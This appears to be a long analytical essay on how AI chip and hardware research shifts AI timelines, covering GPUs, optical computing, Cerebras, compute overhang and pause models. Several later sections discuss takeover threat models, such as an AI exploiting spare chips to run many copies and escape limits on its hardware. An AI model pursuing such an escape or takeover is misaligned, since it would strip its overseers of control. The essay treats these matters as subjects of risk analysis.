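*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research inputs at least doubles research output. If output rises by less, the loop still amplifies the first gain, but only up to a limit. Suppose AI makes every chip 10% better, and each gain in compute leads, through better AI, to a further gain in the next generation. Nobody has measured how large that further gain is, but if it is a third of the previous one, the gains are 10%, 3.3%, 1.1% and so on, which add up to about 15%. That raises the eventual shift from 22 days to 32, with the extra days arriving in increments a year or more apart.

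OpenAI has barely begun to close the loop, because the models that helped design Jalapeño ran on Nvidia's chips. Jalapeño isn't made for training, so at first it can help the next model mainly by earning money and freeing Nvidia chips for other work. But AI design tools can keep improving without this loop. Verkor attributes the improvement between its two versions to better language models and a redesigned system around them, not to better chips. Hardware progress could speed up year after year even if AI-designed chips contribute very little to the AI that designs them, as long as the models keep improving for other reasons.

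The chip-production loop is the slowest, because new factories and data centers take years to build. AI can speed up some of the work behind a new factory. Substrate, a company developing chip manufacturing technology, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, several times faster. But engineers still have to test a new process on real wafers, and crews have to pour concrete and install machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that capable robots will eventually change this by building the factories that make more chips and more robots. Until such robots exist in large numbers, a design tool can improve chips much faster than it can increase the number produced.

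## Why the indirect effects of hardware research are hard to predict

The effects of research on a new kind of hardware are harder to predict than those of improving an existing kind of chip. An engineer who improves an existing kind of chip can reasonably guess how much better it will be and who will buy it. A new technology may never work well enough to sell, and if it does, its users may not be the customers its inventors expected. Years later, it may also make possible something that nobody had in mind at the start.

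In 2021, AI Business reported that the startup Lightmatter planned to begin shipping Envise, a processor that calculates with light, later that year. Lightmatter's current schedule, in *Building What Comes Next*, puts a complete light-based computing system at "2030+." An estimate of the effect on AI timelines based on the original plan would have been off by about nine years.

PsiQuantum's founders set out to build a quantum computer that runs on light. According to *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* (Downing, 2026), the company has now used its expertise to build a prototype switch for linking the chips in AI data centers. An engineer who joined the founders to avoid working on AI could reasonably have estimated, when she joined, that she would have no effect on AI timelines.

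Graphics chips are the best-known example of hardware with an unforeseen use. Engineers developed them for video games, and they later became the basis of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI.

### From video games to AlexNet

Researchers had most of the algorithms for deep learning decades before it worked well. One of them, backpropagation, trains a network by tracing its errors back through the layers. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates it to 1963. Others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988, and by 1989 researchers were using it to train convolutional networks, a design suited to images.

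Training such networks mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, and many of these multiplications can run at the same time. But the ordinary processors of that era worked through instructions one by one and waited for data from memory, so networks with many layers were impractical.

Graphics processing units (GPUs) do many simple calculations in parallel, because drawing an image means repeating the same arithmetic for many points. *Machine Learning FAQ* (Raschka) traces the training of convolutional networks on GPUs back to 2006. In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, a system that made its graphics chips much easier to program for other purposes. *Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) describes how GPUs cut the training time of a network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets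 Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan et al., 2010) reports that GPUs trained large networks more than 40 times as fast as ordinary processors.

The turning point came in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that recognizes what is in a photograph. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, trained it with his fellow student Ilya Sutskever and their adviser Geoffrey Hinton. They used a computer with two Nvidia graphics cards in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025). Tom's Hardware says the cards were GTX 580s, a model made for gamers, and that Nvidia had invested very little in AI at the time. After AlexNet, the share of leading computer vision papers that used neural networks rose from almost none to almost all.

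The 2010 paper by Cireşan and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much GPUs accelerated deep learning. It reports that computing power per euro had been growing 100- to 1,000-fold per decade. At those rates, ordinary processors would have needed five to eight years to match GPUs that were 40 times faster.

The true figure could be higher, because ordinary processors improved more slowly after 2010, or lower, because a rich company could have used more processors instead of GPUs. In 2012, Google trained a network to recognize cats on 16,000 processor cores. A year later, another team solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Besides GPUs, AlexNet needed ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's team at Stanford had completed in 2009.

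Speeding up AI by even a few years is far more than the days or weeks that a better AI chip usually saves. Someone choosing a job at a graphics company in 1999 had little chance of foreseeing that effect, but by 2009 the evidence was in the proceedings of a leading machine learning conference. Long-term effects can become easier to predict well before they arrive, so an engineer who can't judge a project today may be able to judge it in three years.

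### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than rival ideas. Neural networks fared poorly for about three decades because they didn't suit the available hardware, then succeeded when GPUs became programmable.

Engineers had tried to build special machines for AI before they used GPUs. The Connection Machine of 1985 suited logic programs, which most AI researchers then favored, but not neural networks. Its maker went bankrupt after funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran out. An analog chip for neural networks followed in 1991 and looked promising, but every new version required custom silicon and too few people wanted to buy the chip, whereas gamers bought enough GPUs to keep them in production.

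Hooker thinks specialized AI chips make the lottery worse. Her main example is capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks meant to handle rotated objects better. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which are optimized for multiplying grids of numbers. A chip company needs its design to stay useful for more than three years, so it builds for the models that customers already run.

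Hooker acknowledges that this theory is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. Capsule networks may simply be a worse idea. The Transformer provides a partial test. It probably benefited from suiting GPUs, since it processes all the words of a training text in parallel. But this can't be the whole reason for its success, because Gundlach and colleagues measured an advantage in the amount of computation it needed, not in its running speed.

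The hardware lottery puts unconventional hardware at a disadvantage. Buyers test a new chip on today's models, which researchers developed on GPUs. Models that would suit the new chip better may not exist yet, because nobody has had the chip to develop them on. The easiest way into the market is therefore to make an improvement that requires little change to existing software, such as better links between chips.

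Because of the lottery, a hardware project can even delay AI capabilities instead of speeding them up. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimized for Transformers could lead researchers to neglect other designs, such as text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. A faster Transformer chip makes everything Transformers can do arrive sooner, but it could delay the most capable AI if that turns out to need a different design.

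Software makes the effects of hardware research even harder to predict. Soon after GPT-4's release, Brian, an essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that researchers favor operations that already have fast kernels. Brian also argued that kernel optimization had used up its easy gains and that AI progress was slowing or about to slow. AlphaEvolve's faster kernels and the continued growth in price-performance have since shown that both claims were wrong.

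AI may now be weakening the hardware lottery, because it can write fast kernels for a new chip, as it did for OpenAI's Jalapeño. If a startup can get good software for an unusual chip in weeks, it is more likely to succeed than the history of such startups suggests.

### Computing with light

Lightmatter has changed purpose twice. Its founder Nicholas Harris told MIT News that he was building optical circuits for quantum computing when he realized they could also run neural networks. He and two colleagues started the company in 2017.

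In 2021, Lightmatter said Envise could run some models up to ten times as fast as servers with the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. BigDATAwire (2021) also reports a claim that one Envise server could do seven times as much work as an Nvidia system for the same power. But Envise is an analog device that represents numbers by the properties of light instead of by exact digits, which makes it less accurate. Lightmatter therefore marketed it for inference, not training.

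Four years later, Lightmatter had a working processor. The company's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) reports that the processor ran several standard neural networks, including the language model BERT, nearly as accurately as a 32-bit digital computer. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, or about 0.8 trillion per watt. Nvidia's specifications for the A100, released in 2020, work out to almost the same figure. The promised sevenfold advantage had not appeared, though the comparison is a little unfair to a research prototype.

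Meanwhile, AI arithmetic has become less precise, which favors optical processors because their energy use rises exponentially with precision. Developers have gone from 32-bit numbers to as few as 4 bits for some work. Yet the company is "fully committed" to connecting chips, according to the same article. In October 2026, Lightmatter (2026) unveiled optical links that sit in the same package as a chip, along with lasers that supply their light.

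Salience Labs made a similar move. The British startup grew out of research at Oxford and Münster that aimed to build an optical computer, but it now has a 32-port switch that sends light directly from one fiber to another, and it plans 64- and 128-port versions (Morgan, 2026, *Salience Labs Wants To Scale Up AI With Silicon Photonics Optical Switch*). AMD's and Intel's venture funds took part in its $125 million funding round (Stanciuc, 2026, *Salience Labs raises $125M for optical AI switches, then expands in California*).

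Demand for such switches already exists. Google uses switches with tiny moving mirrors to link up to 9,216 TPUs. Its switches have 136 ports, compared with eight on PsiQuantum's prototype, so PsiQuantum is still far from matching them.

Some companies are still trying to calculate with light. In November 2026, Q.ANT introduced a new version of its optical processor and used it to perform Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its component frequencies, for a language model. This demonstration is a long way from regular use in a data center.

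Companies like Lightmatter probably have some effect on AI, even though optical computing did not replace GPUs by 2026. Lightmatter set out to build optical processors, then turned to optical links that carry data between chips. AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so better links could do more for AI than the processors would have done. Someone who correctly predicted in 2021 that optical computing would not replace GPUs by 2026 could therefore still have misjudged how the research would affect AI.

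### A chip the size of a wafer

Chip factories print many chips on a round wafer of silicon and then cut it up. Cerebras, an American company, makes a single giant chip from nearly the whole wafer, so data can travel between its parts without leaving the silicon. Every wafer has flaws, which had caused earlier attempts at such large chips to fail. Cerebras builds in spare circuits and routes data around the flaws.

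Cerebras introduced its first wafer-sized chip in 2019 and has since found large customers. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, reports that the company's adjusted revenue rose 70% from a year earlier to $230.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, though it was not yet profitable. Cerebras also had a $26 billion order backlog, much of it from OpenAI, and had recently signed deals with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft.

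Cerebras's revenue from cloud and other services rose 265% in a year to $141.9 million, while its hardware sales fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). The shift toward cloud services may help the company get around the hardware lottery, because customers who pay to use a running model never have to program the chip.

Cerebras's technology clearly works, but its effect on AI timelines has been small so far. Nvidia's revenue is about 500 times as large as Cerebras's. If Cerebras received 0.2% of the world's spending on AI chips and delivered twice as much computing power per dollar as its rivals, it would shift timelines by less than a day, according to the formula for a one-time gain.

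The $26 billion in orders could change this. At the current pace, Cerebras would need 28 years to fill them, so it will fail to deliver unless it grows very quickly. Its prospects also depend on its competitors' problems. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive, told analysts that long waits for GPUs create an opportunity for his company. An engineer who joined Cerebras in its early years could not have known that such a shortage would help sell its chips.

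### Is there already enough computing?

Unforeseen uses of hardware can also be good for society, so anyone who wants to slow hardware progress has to consider what would be lost. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues on other grounds that faster hardware progress is probably undesirable, but he grants that past progress had large benefits. For example, cheap computers led to the internet, which helped people concerned about AI risk find each other. He thinks further gains of this kind matter less, because hardware is "already good enough" for many applications that help people communicate and deliberate. He also doubts that slow hardware is holding these applications back.

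In *Superintelligence 27*, notes for a 2015 reading group on Bostrom's book, Kenzi Amodei agrees that people probably shouldn't celebrate faster hardware but objects to this particular argument. People probably felt they had enough machines in the 1800s and plenty of computation in the 1960s. They would have been wrong, and there is no obvious way to tell Bostrom's judgment apart from theirs.

Events since 2014 support Amodei. Language models can translate a conversation, summarize a long law or explain a medical result, all of which help people communicate and deliberate. These models needed far more computing power than anyone could afford when Bostrom wrote, so he was wrong about at least some of the applications he had in mind.

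But these benefits came from the same technology that worries him, so they don't prove that the extra hardware was good on balance. Amodei's argument that people can't foresee the best uses of faster chips also applies to the worst uses.

The comparison to the 1960s is also imperfect because the engineer's decision would only slow hardware progress a little, not stop it. Stopping progress in the 1960s would have deprived the world of the internet, but slowing it a little would only have delayed the internet. If turning down a job delays every future use of a chip by two days, the unknown benefits and the unknown dangers both arrive two days late. For most technologies, such a delay does small but real harm, since people who would have benefited in those two days lose out. Bostrom's position requires only that this harm be small compared with the risk that the delay avoids, not that society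 already has all the computing it will ever need.

### What can still be forecast

The most useful thing to know about an unconventional project is how far it is from production. Hooker estimated in 2020 that a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and that hardware based on new materials takes 10 to 20 years. Leading chips now cost several times as much to develop, though AI has begun to shorten the design work. If an engineer expects powerful AI by 2032, a new material still in the laboratory in 2026 will almost certainly arrive too late to affect the date.

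How soon new hardware speeds up AI depends partly on whether it works with current software. A better optical link can speed up existing models as soon as somebody installs it, while a processor with unusual arithmetic needs new kernels and perhaps new models. Someone judging a project can ask the company whether a customer's model runs on the hardware without changes, and how fast.

Signed contracts are better evidence of likely buyers than a company's stated purpose. It also helps to ask who else has the problem the technology solves. PsiQuantum needed optical switches that lose very little light. AI data center operators need them too, so their interest was easier to foresee than the use of graphics chips in AI.

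Past success rates are useful only if they include the failures. Lightmatter, Salience Labs and Q.ANT all survived long enough to announce products in 2026, so judging by them alone makes optical hardware look safer than it is. In 2021, AI Business named five other companies developing optical chips. A fair success rate would start from a list like that and include the outcome for every company on it.

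### Estimating an effect that could go either way

Suppose the engineer is considering a 200-person startup that wants to build an optical processor. The startup could delay AI, because if the processor fails, 200 people will have spent years on it that they could have spent improving ordinary chips. In the earlier example, a team of that size brought AI forward by one to two days, so she counts one day of delay in every case.

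She then lists what else could happen, using the slower growth rate for compute and ignoring rivals. If the startup turns to optical links that add 10% to a fifth of the world's AI computing, AI arrives eight days earlier, or seven after subtracting the day of delay. If the processor succeeds and adds 50% to a fifth of the total, AI arrives a net 37 days earlier. The processor might also allow a new approach to AI, as graphics chips did, and bring AI a year closer. The probabilities are her own guesses.

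| Outcome | Probability | Effect on AI's arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing reaches the market | 70% | 1 day later |
| The company turns to optical links | 18% | 7 days earlier |
| The processor succeeds | 11% | 37 days earlier |
| It opens a new approach to AI | 1% | 1 year earlier |

Multiplying each effect by its probability and adding them up gives

−0.7 + 1.3 + 4.1 + 3.7 = about 8 days earlier on average

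She could report this as an average of 8 days earlier, with an 80% range from 1 day later to 37 days earlier, and a 70% chance that the project delays AI. If she said only that the project accelerates AI, she would be right on average but probably wrong about what happens.

Almost half of the average comes from the 1% chance of a new approach. If she raised that chance to 3% and lowered the chance of failure by the same amount, the average would rise to 16 days. If she removed that outcome, the average would fall below 5 days. She has no evidence that can distinguish 1% from 3%, so she should state the average with and without that outcome.

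She may also be unsure whether earlier AI is worse. Say she is 75% confident that it is, whatever happens to the startup. The project does harm if it accelerates AI and earlier is worse, or if it delays AI and earlier is better:

0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.40

The project then has a 60% chance of doing good, mostly because it may fail. But it could speed AI up by much more than it could slow it down. If a day of acceleration does as much harm when earlier AI is worse as it does good when earlier AI is better, the project's expected effect is still harmful, equivalent to about four days of acceleration that is certain to be bad.

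## Whether more and cheaper compute makes AI riskier

The engineer's 75% confidence that earlier AI is worse was only an assumption. Bostrom argued for a similar view in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, concluding that faster hardware progress is probably bad. Nine years later, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued that reaching powerful AI sooner may be safer, partly because less spare computing power will have built up by then. Both considered how hardware affects not only when powerful AI arrives but also how quickly AI improves once it is about as capable as people.

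### Bostrom's case against faster hardware

Bostrom distinguishes step risks from state risks. A step risk comes from a transition, such as creating the first superintelligent AI, and people face it once, however long they wait. A state risk comes from remaining in a dangerous situation, such as a world with nuclear weapons, so it grows with time. Faster hardware leaves less time to prepare for superintelligent AI, but it also shortens people's exposure to other dangers before it arrives. Bostrom thinks the state risks before AI are low compared with the step risk of AI, so he would prefer more time to prepare.

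Suppose superintelligent AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives now, and an extra year of preparation would lower this to 19.6%. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the combined chance of catastrophe from all other dangers is less than about 0.5% a year.

Some of Bostrom's other arguments would apply even if the date stayed the same. As *Superintelligence 27* explains, cheap compute lets people build powerful AI by brute force, with worse algorithms, before they understand how it works. Today's language models fit this description fairly well, although researchers also need compute to study them.

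More hardware could also make takeoff faster by creating a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that AI could exploit suddenly once algorithms or rules allow. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, describes a "crossover" at which AI itself supplies most of the work of improving AI. If chips are plentiful at that point, the AI can run many copies of itself. People would have less time to respond and would find it harder to limit the AI's access to hardware. Bostrom sees one advantage in a fast takeoff, because the leader may get too far ahead for anyone to compete, which would prevent a struggle among rival powers. Whether that outcome is good depends on who or what the leader is.

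Finally, cheap hardware gives small projects a better chance, and Bostrom expects them to be less careful. If training a dangerous AI costs $1 billion today and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same training will cost $37 million in three years on today's chips, or $11 million if price-performance also keeps improving by 49% a year. Most of that reduction comes from better algorithms, so stopping all hardware progress would delay the $11 million version by only about a year.

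Bostrom counts the past benefits of faster hardware to society in its favor. He also grants that people alive today, who will probably die within a century unless advanced technology saves them, have more reason to want speed than future generations do.

### The Great Filter reply

In the same notes, Kenzi Amodei questions whether the other dangers are low. Astronomers can detect roughly 10^22 stars, but nobody has seen a sign of another civilization. At least one step between an ordinary star and a civilization that spreads through space, known as the Great Filter, must therefore be extremely unlikely. The filter may lie in the past, for example if life hardly ever begins. If it lies ahead, something nearly always stops civilizations at about humanity's stage.

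Amodei argues that runaway AI is a poor candidate for a future filter, because an AI that took over its planet and then spread through space would be as visible as the civilization that built it. A future filter would more likely be some other danger, perhaps one nobody has thought of, and it would probably come before superintelligent AI. Amodei also gives a reason to think the filter is in the future. If it is, many civilizations reach humanity's stage, so an observer is more likely to be at that stage than if almost none get this far.

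One reader replied that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving the planet. Another thought that the known dangers, even added together, don't look nearly deadly enough to be the filter, and took this as evidence that the filter is in the past. The argument also depends on a disputed way of reasoning about one's own place in the universe, and it supports faster chips only if AI would protect people from the unknown danger. Anyone who accepts the argument and these assumptions should put the risk from other dangers well above 0.5% a year, which would make waiting a mistake in the earlier example.

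### The overhang argument for speed

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that the safest combination is an early start and a slow takeoff. He thought an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang."

If the best AI needs most of the chips that any developer can gather, a breakthrough can't produce a million copies overnight, and developers have to improve AI in steps that everyone can see. If they waited ten years while chips kept getting cheaper, whoever resumed the work could skip several of those steps. Time during takeoff may also be more useful than time before it, because researchers can study AI that is nearly dangerous instead of guessing what it will be like. In that case, giving up a year now to make takeoff six months longer could be worthwhile, which would strengthen the case against waiting.

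A serious objection to pausing AI research while chip research continues is that the pause could end in explosive advances, as Bostrom warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In an extreme case, the pause might last until dangerous AI can run on consumer hardware, which nobody could govern.

But the overhang argument favors using existing chips sooner, not making more of them. The journalist Garrison Lovely made this criticism in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety*, after reports in early 2024 that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand chip production. Even 1% of that sum would have nearly doubled the world's yearly spending on chipmaking equipment. More chips would add to the overhang Altman had said he wanted to avoid. Lovely later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. If Altman's argument is right, it counts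 against his plan, though his inconsistency doesn't refute the argument.

In the discussion below the essay, Logan Zoellner defended the plan, arguing that progress on every front leaves less for the first AGI to exploit suddenly. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered with two thought experiments. If a century of progress happened overnight, extremely powerful AI would arrive the next day, so bringing AI forward can make takeoff faster. If everyone on Earth hibernated for 20 years and then resumed work, takeoff would be no faster than before, so delay alone doesn't cause an overhang. Anyone who wants a slow takeoff should therefore work out which scarce input is holding back dangerous AI and leave it scarce, whatever else they speed up. Byrnes noted that many people think the input is chips, and asked what else Zoellner had in mind. Zoellner had no answer, and conceded having perhaps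 "got carried away" with the idea.

Gerald Monroe, who works on AI accelerators, had a better defense. He argued that an overhang includes only the chips that AI could suddenly take over. If each new chip goes straight to a developer who uses it to train and test AI, problems should appear gradually. Chips designed for today's models may also be unable to run a very different AI. Byrnes replied that chip factories make whatever sells, and that new factories for specialized chips would free older ones to make more flexible chips.

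Even chips in constant use can become an overhang. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe two ways this can happen in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When a training run ends, the chips that trained the AI can run many copies of it. An AI that needs a large part of the world's chips might also discover algorithms that let a thousand smarter AIs run on the same hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is plenty of room for such efficiency gains, since a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses as much as a large light bulb.

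They also argue that intelligence may have thresholds, because the change from chimpanzees to humans was gradual but still too quick for other animals to adapt. One case from evolution is weak evidence about the speed of AI progress. The point about training doesn't depend on this threshold argument, and is consistent with the calculation by Chan and colleagues that one developer's compute could support the equivalent of millions of researchers.

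### When a faster chip shortens the warning

Suppose people start to take AI's dangers seriously when developers reach a certain level of compute, and dangerous AI becomes possible at 6.25 times that level. Compute grows 2.5-fold a year, so the warning period lasts two years. A new chip then makes all AI computing 50% faster at once, which equals 162 days of growth by the formula for a one-time gain.

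| | Warning level | Danger level | Warning period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new chip | January 2029 | January 2031 | 24 months |
| New chip in January 2028 | July 2028 | July 2030 | 24 months |
| New chip in January 2030 | January 2029 | July 2030 | 19 months |

If the chip arrives before the warning level is reached, the warning and the danger both come earlier by the same amount, so the warning period starts sooner but stays the same length. People lose 162 days in which they could have prepared, but this loss is small if hardly anyone prepares before the warning. If the chip arrives during the warning period, only the danger comes earlier, and people lose more than a fifth of the time in which they would have been paying attention.

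In practice, new chips enter the stock gradually. If the chip went on sale on the day of the warning, and each year's purchases added to the stock at the usual rate, the warning period would still shrink by more than four months. If a design tool raised annual compute growth from 2.5-fold to threefold before the warning, the period would start earlier and shrink to 20 months.

The example assumes that compute is the bottleneck. Dangerous AI might instead depend on an algorithm that nobody will find until January 2031, however many chips there are. The new chip would then not change when dangerous AI arrives, and an estimate that counted only days of acceleration would put the chip's effect at zero. But developers could run 50% more copies of the AI as soon as they had the algorithm.

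### People who would benefit sooner

The case for speed that owes least to overhang is that people are dying. Bostrom (2026) puts the number at 170,000 a day, and hopes that superintelligent AI could cure diseases and reverse aging. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without such AI, and would have about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. Building it at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, then raises life expectancy if

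(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The formula leaves out future generations and compares building superintelligent AI now with never building it, so it does not imply that a 97% risk is acceptable. In a reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not endorse, all things considered, a view that counts only existing people. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still calls the position abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*. At 58, he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

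If waiting makes AI safer, the comparison changes. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay costs about 62 million lives, or 0.76% of everyone alive. So even for someone who cares only about existing people, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. (This makes the cost of waiting look as high as possible, because it assumes that AI would end nearly all deaths immediately. Bostrom notes that new treatments need long clinical trials.)

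He expects safety research to advance fastest once AGI exists and researchers can study the real system. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

Faster chips help this plan by bringing AGI closer, but chips keep improving during the pause, so more developers could afford to break it. The case for faster chips is stronger if they have other good uses. Gwern worries that slower chips would slow economic growth and lead to more deaths in poor countries, and this concern applies even if AI never cures aging.

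### National competition

Governments have another reason to want faster hardware. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarizes an essay in which Dario Amodei argues that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He favors controls on chip exports to China, among other measures.

A better chip helps a country in this race only if its rivals don't get it too. If American developers alone received 10% more compute, they would gain 22 to 38 days by the earlier formula. They could use that time for safety work and still stay ahead, which is probably the best safety argument for faster hardware. But nothing requires them to, and a company that fears its American competitors may use all of its new chips to go faster.

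Going slower may also reduce the American lead over China less than it seems. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) points out that Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy. The group has also proposed that the United States and China agree on a temporary pause. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who reject the view that superintelligent AI would inevitably destroy humanity, have criticized the idea.

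Some people want both more hardware and the ability to slow AI development. IFP recommends that Congress make sure companies can build data centers in America, and that the government work with China on guidelines and verification for rapid AI progress. These recommendations fit together if the government can slow AI development when it needs to, but otherwise the extra data centers only add compute.

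### How much safety a month buys

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" AI research done by AI. The AI Futures Project responded with a hypothetical example in which takeoff, the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors could limit each company's risk, that chance might fall to about 40% without the US losing its lead over China.

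Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, turns the example into a model. Danger accumulates as "hazard," and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to a total of 1.386. Safety research builds knowledge that lowers all later hazard. For a short pause in AI development,

value of a month = m × A − w

where A is the hazard still ahead, m is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and w is the hazard of running the current AI for another month. To match the fall from 75% to 40%, which Gan treats as the result of a 12-month pause, safety research has to remove about 8.3% of later hazard each month. At the start of takeoff, the value of a month is

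0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117

or about 3 percentage points of risk. In the same month, 0.06% of the world's population would die from ordinary causes, so in this scenario the pause is worthwhile even for someone who cares only about people alive now.

A pause becomes less valuable as takeoff proceeds. After month 15.9, it adds risk, because the current AI is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to prevent. The AI Futures Project instead expects late months to be worth more, because smarter AI can help with safety research. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause that moves research compute to safety. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, the best time to pause is still the beginning. The best time moves to month 9 only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless for later models. Even then, waiting lowers the risk only from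 30% to 27%.

All of this depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured in these units. The 75% is also much higher than many other estimates. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median answers were 5 to 10%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that slower research can add risk because people spend longer exposed to dangerous models. In its model, this happens if the safety measures would leave a risk above about 49% instead of 40%, or if more than about 79% of the hazard comes from having dangerous AI in the world rather than from creating more capable AI.

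### Compute for safety research

A faster chip speeds up the whole takeoff, so its effect isn't simply the reverse of a pause. In Gan's model, the speed of capability research rises with the square root of compute. If developers had 10% more compute throughout, takeoff would last about 17.5 months instead of 18. About 14 of the 16 days lost come from the first 15 months, and fewer than two come from the last three months, when three-quarters of the danger arises. The extra compute raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 76%.

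This result assumes that safety research gains nothing from the extra compute, because in the model its speed depends on its share of compute, not the amount. That seems too pessimistic. Some safety research needs large experiments, and companies can use more compute to monitor their AI more closely. Gan assumes that, at the usual pace, half of safety progress depends on compute. If 10% more compute sped up that half by 5%, as it does capability research, the chance of catastrophe would stay at about 75%, because the faster safety progress would make up for the lost days.

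Growing compute also helps a developer that pauses. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months and half of it normally goes to capability research. A developer that pauses for a year can then follow its original capability path with an eighth of its compute and give the rest to safety. If compute doubled only once a year, it would need a quarter. But safety research has diminishing returns, so the faster hardware growth would speed up safety learning after the pause by only about 6%.

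Whether the engineer's chip does harm depends on the same assumptions. If it adds 0.5% to the world's compute and keeps that advantage until takeoff, it brings AI forward by up to two days. At best, that saves 340,000 people who would have died of ordinary causes. In the scenario with a 75% risk of catastrophe, the chip also raises that risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or nearly 5 million expected deaths if a catastrophe kills everyone. With a 5% risk, it adds about 660,000 expected deaths, still more than the number of people it saves. But if extra compute helps safety research as much as capability research, the chip adds almost no expected deaths and does more good than harm for people alive today.

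## Criteria for telling accelerating work from safety-enabling work

An engineer can't calculate expected deaths for every job offer, especially when the answer depends on numbers nobody has measured. Several people have proposed simpler tests. Some tests compare a project's effect on safety with its effect on AI capabilities, while others go by the type of work or the speed of the finished chip.

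### Protective and dangerous technologies

Differential technology development is the principle of advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Bostrom described it in *Superintelligence*, and *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) expanded it into a principle that governments could apply across many technologies. The paper starts from climate policy, where governments helped low-emission technologies advance sooner. A protective technology can reduce the risk from a dangerous one, as a vaccine does, or replace it, as a wind farm replaces a coal plant. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, compares the idea to the Mohists' work in ancient China, where they taught cities to withstand sieges so that wars of conquest would become impractical.

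The principle is easy to apply when the protective technology and the dangerous one are separate, but developers can use the same chips to train a more dangerous model and to test it for hidden flaws. Some protective technologies also depend on the dangerous one. For example, companies use AI models to monitor other AI models, so they may not be able to build better monitors until they have better models.

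A substitute for a dangerous technology lowers risk only if people then use less of the original, which is harder to achieve with chips than with power plants. Suppose a company sells a chip as a safer substitute for Nvidia's because it can run finished AI models but can't train new ones. While chips are scarce, a developer who buys the new chips can use them to serve customers and move its Nvidia chips to training.

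Slowing every dangerous technology at once would take a lot of coordination, but *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying AI alone by a year could still reduce the total risk, because AI is probably more dangerous than synthetic biology or nanotechnology. Delaying it for centuries would not, because the gains from safety research would shrink while the other dangers continued. An engineer can therefore apply the principle to AI chips without a plan for every other technology.

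### Why a good ratio can mislead

Comparing protective and dangerous effects usually means looking at a ratio, and a ratio can improve while the danger grows. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) includes a simple model in which this happens. Large organizations' capabilities grow by a fraction g each year, and small organizations, some of them dangerous, reach the same level T years later. If s measures how much of this progress helps defenders and o how much helps attackers, then

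defense / attack = (s / o) × (1 + g)^T

Faster progress raises the ratio because a lag of T years then means a larger gap in capability. With a ten-year lag, increasing g from 2% to 3% raises the ratio by 10%. After 30 years, however, the small organizations' means of attack are also 22% greater than they would have been with g at 2%. Whether this makes the world safer depends on whether defenders can use their larger lead to stop attacks.

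AI could shorten the lag by giving small organizations capabilities that only large ones would otherwise have. If it gives them half of those capabilities, faster progress improves the ratio by about 4% instead of 10%, and if it gives them all, faster progress doesn't improve the ratio. The model also assumes that the danger comes from organizations that lag behind. Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to come from the leading developers' own systems, and a lag doesn't protect against those.

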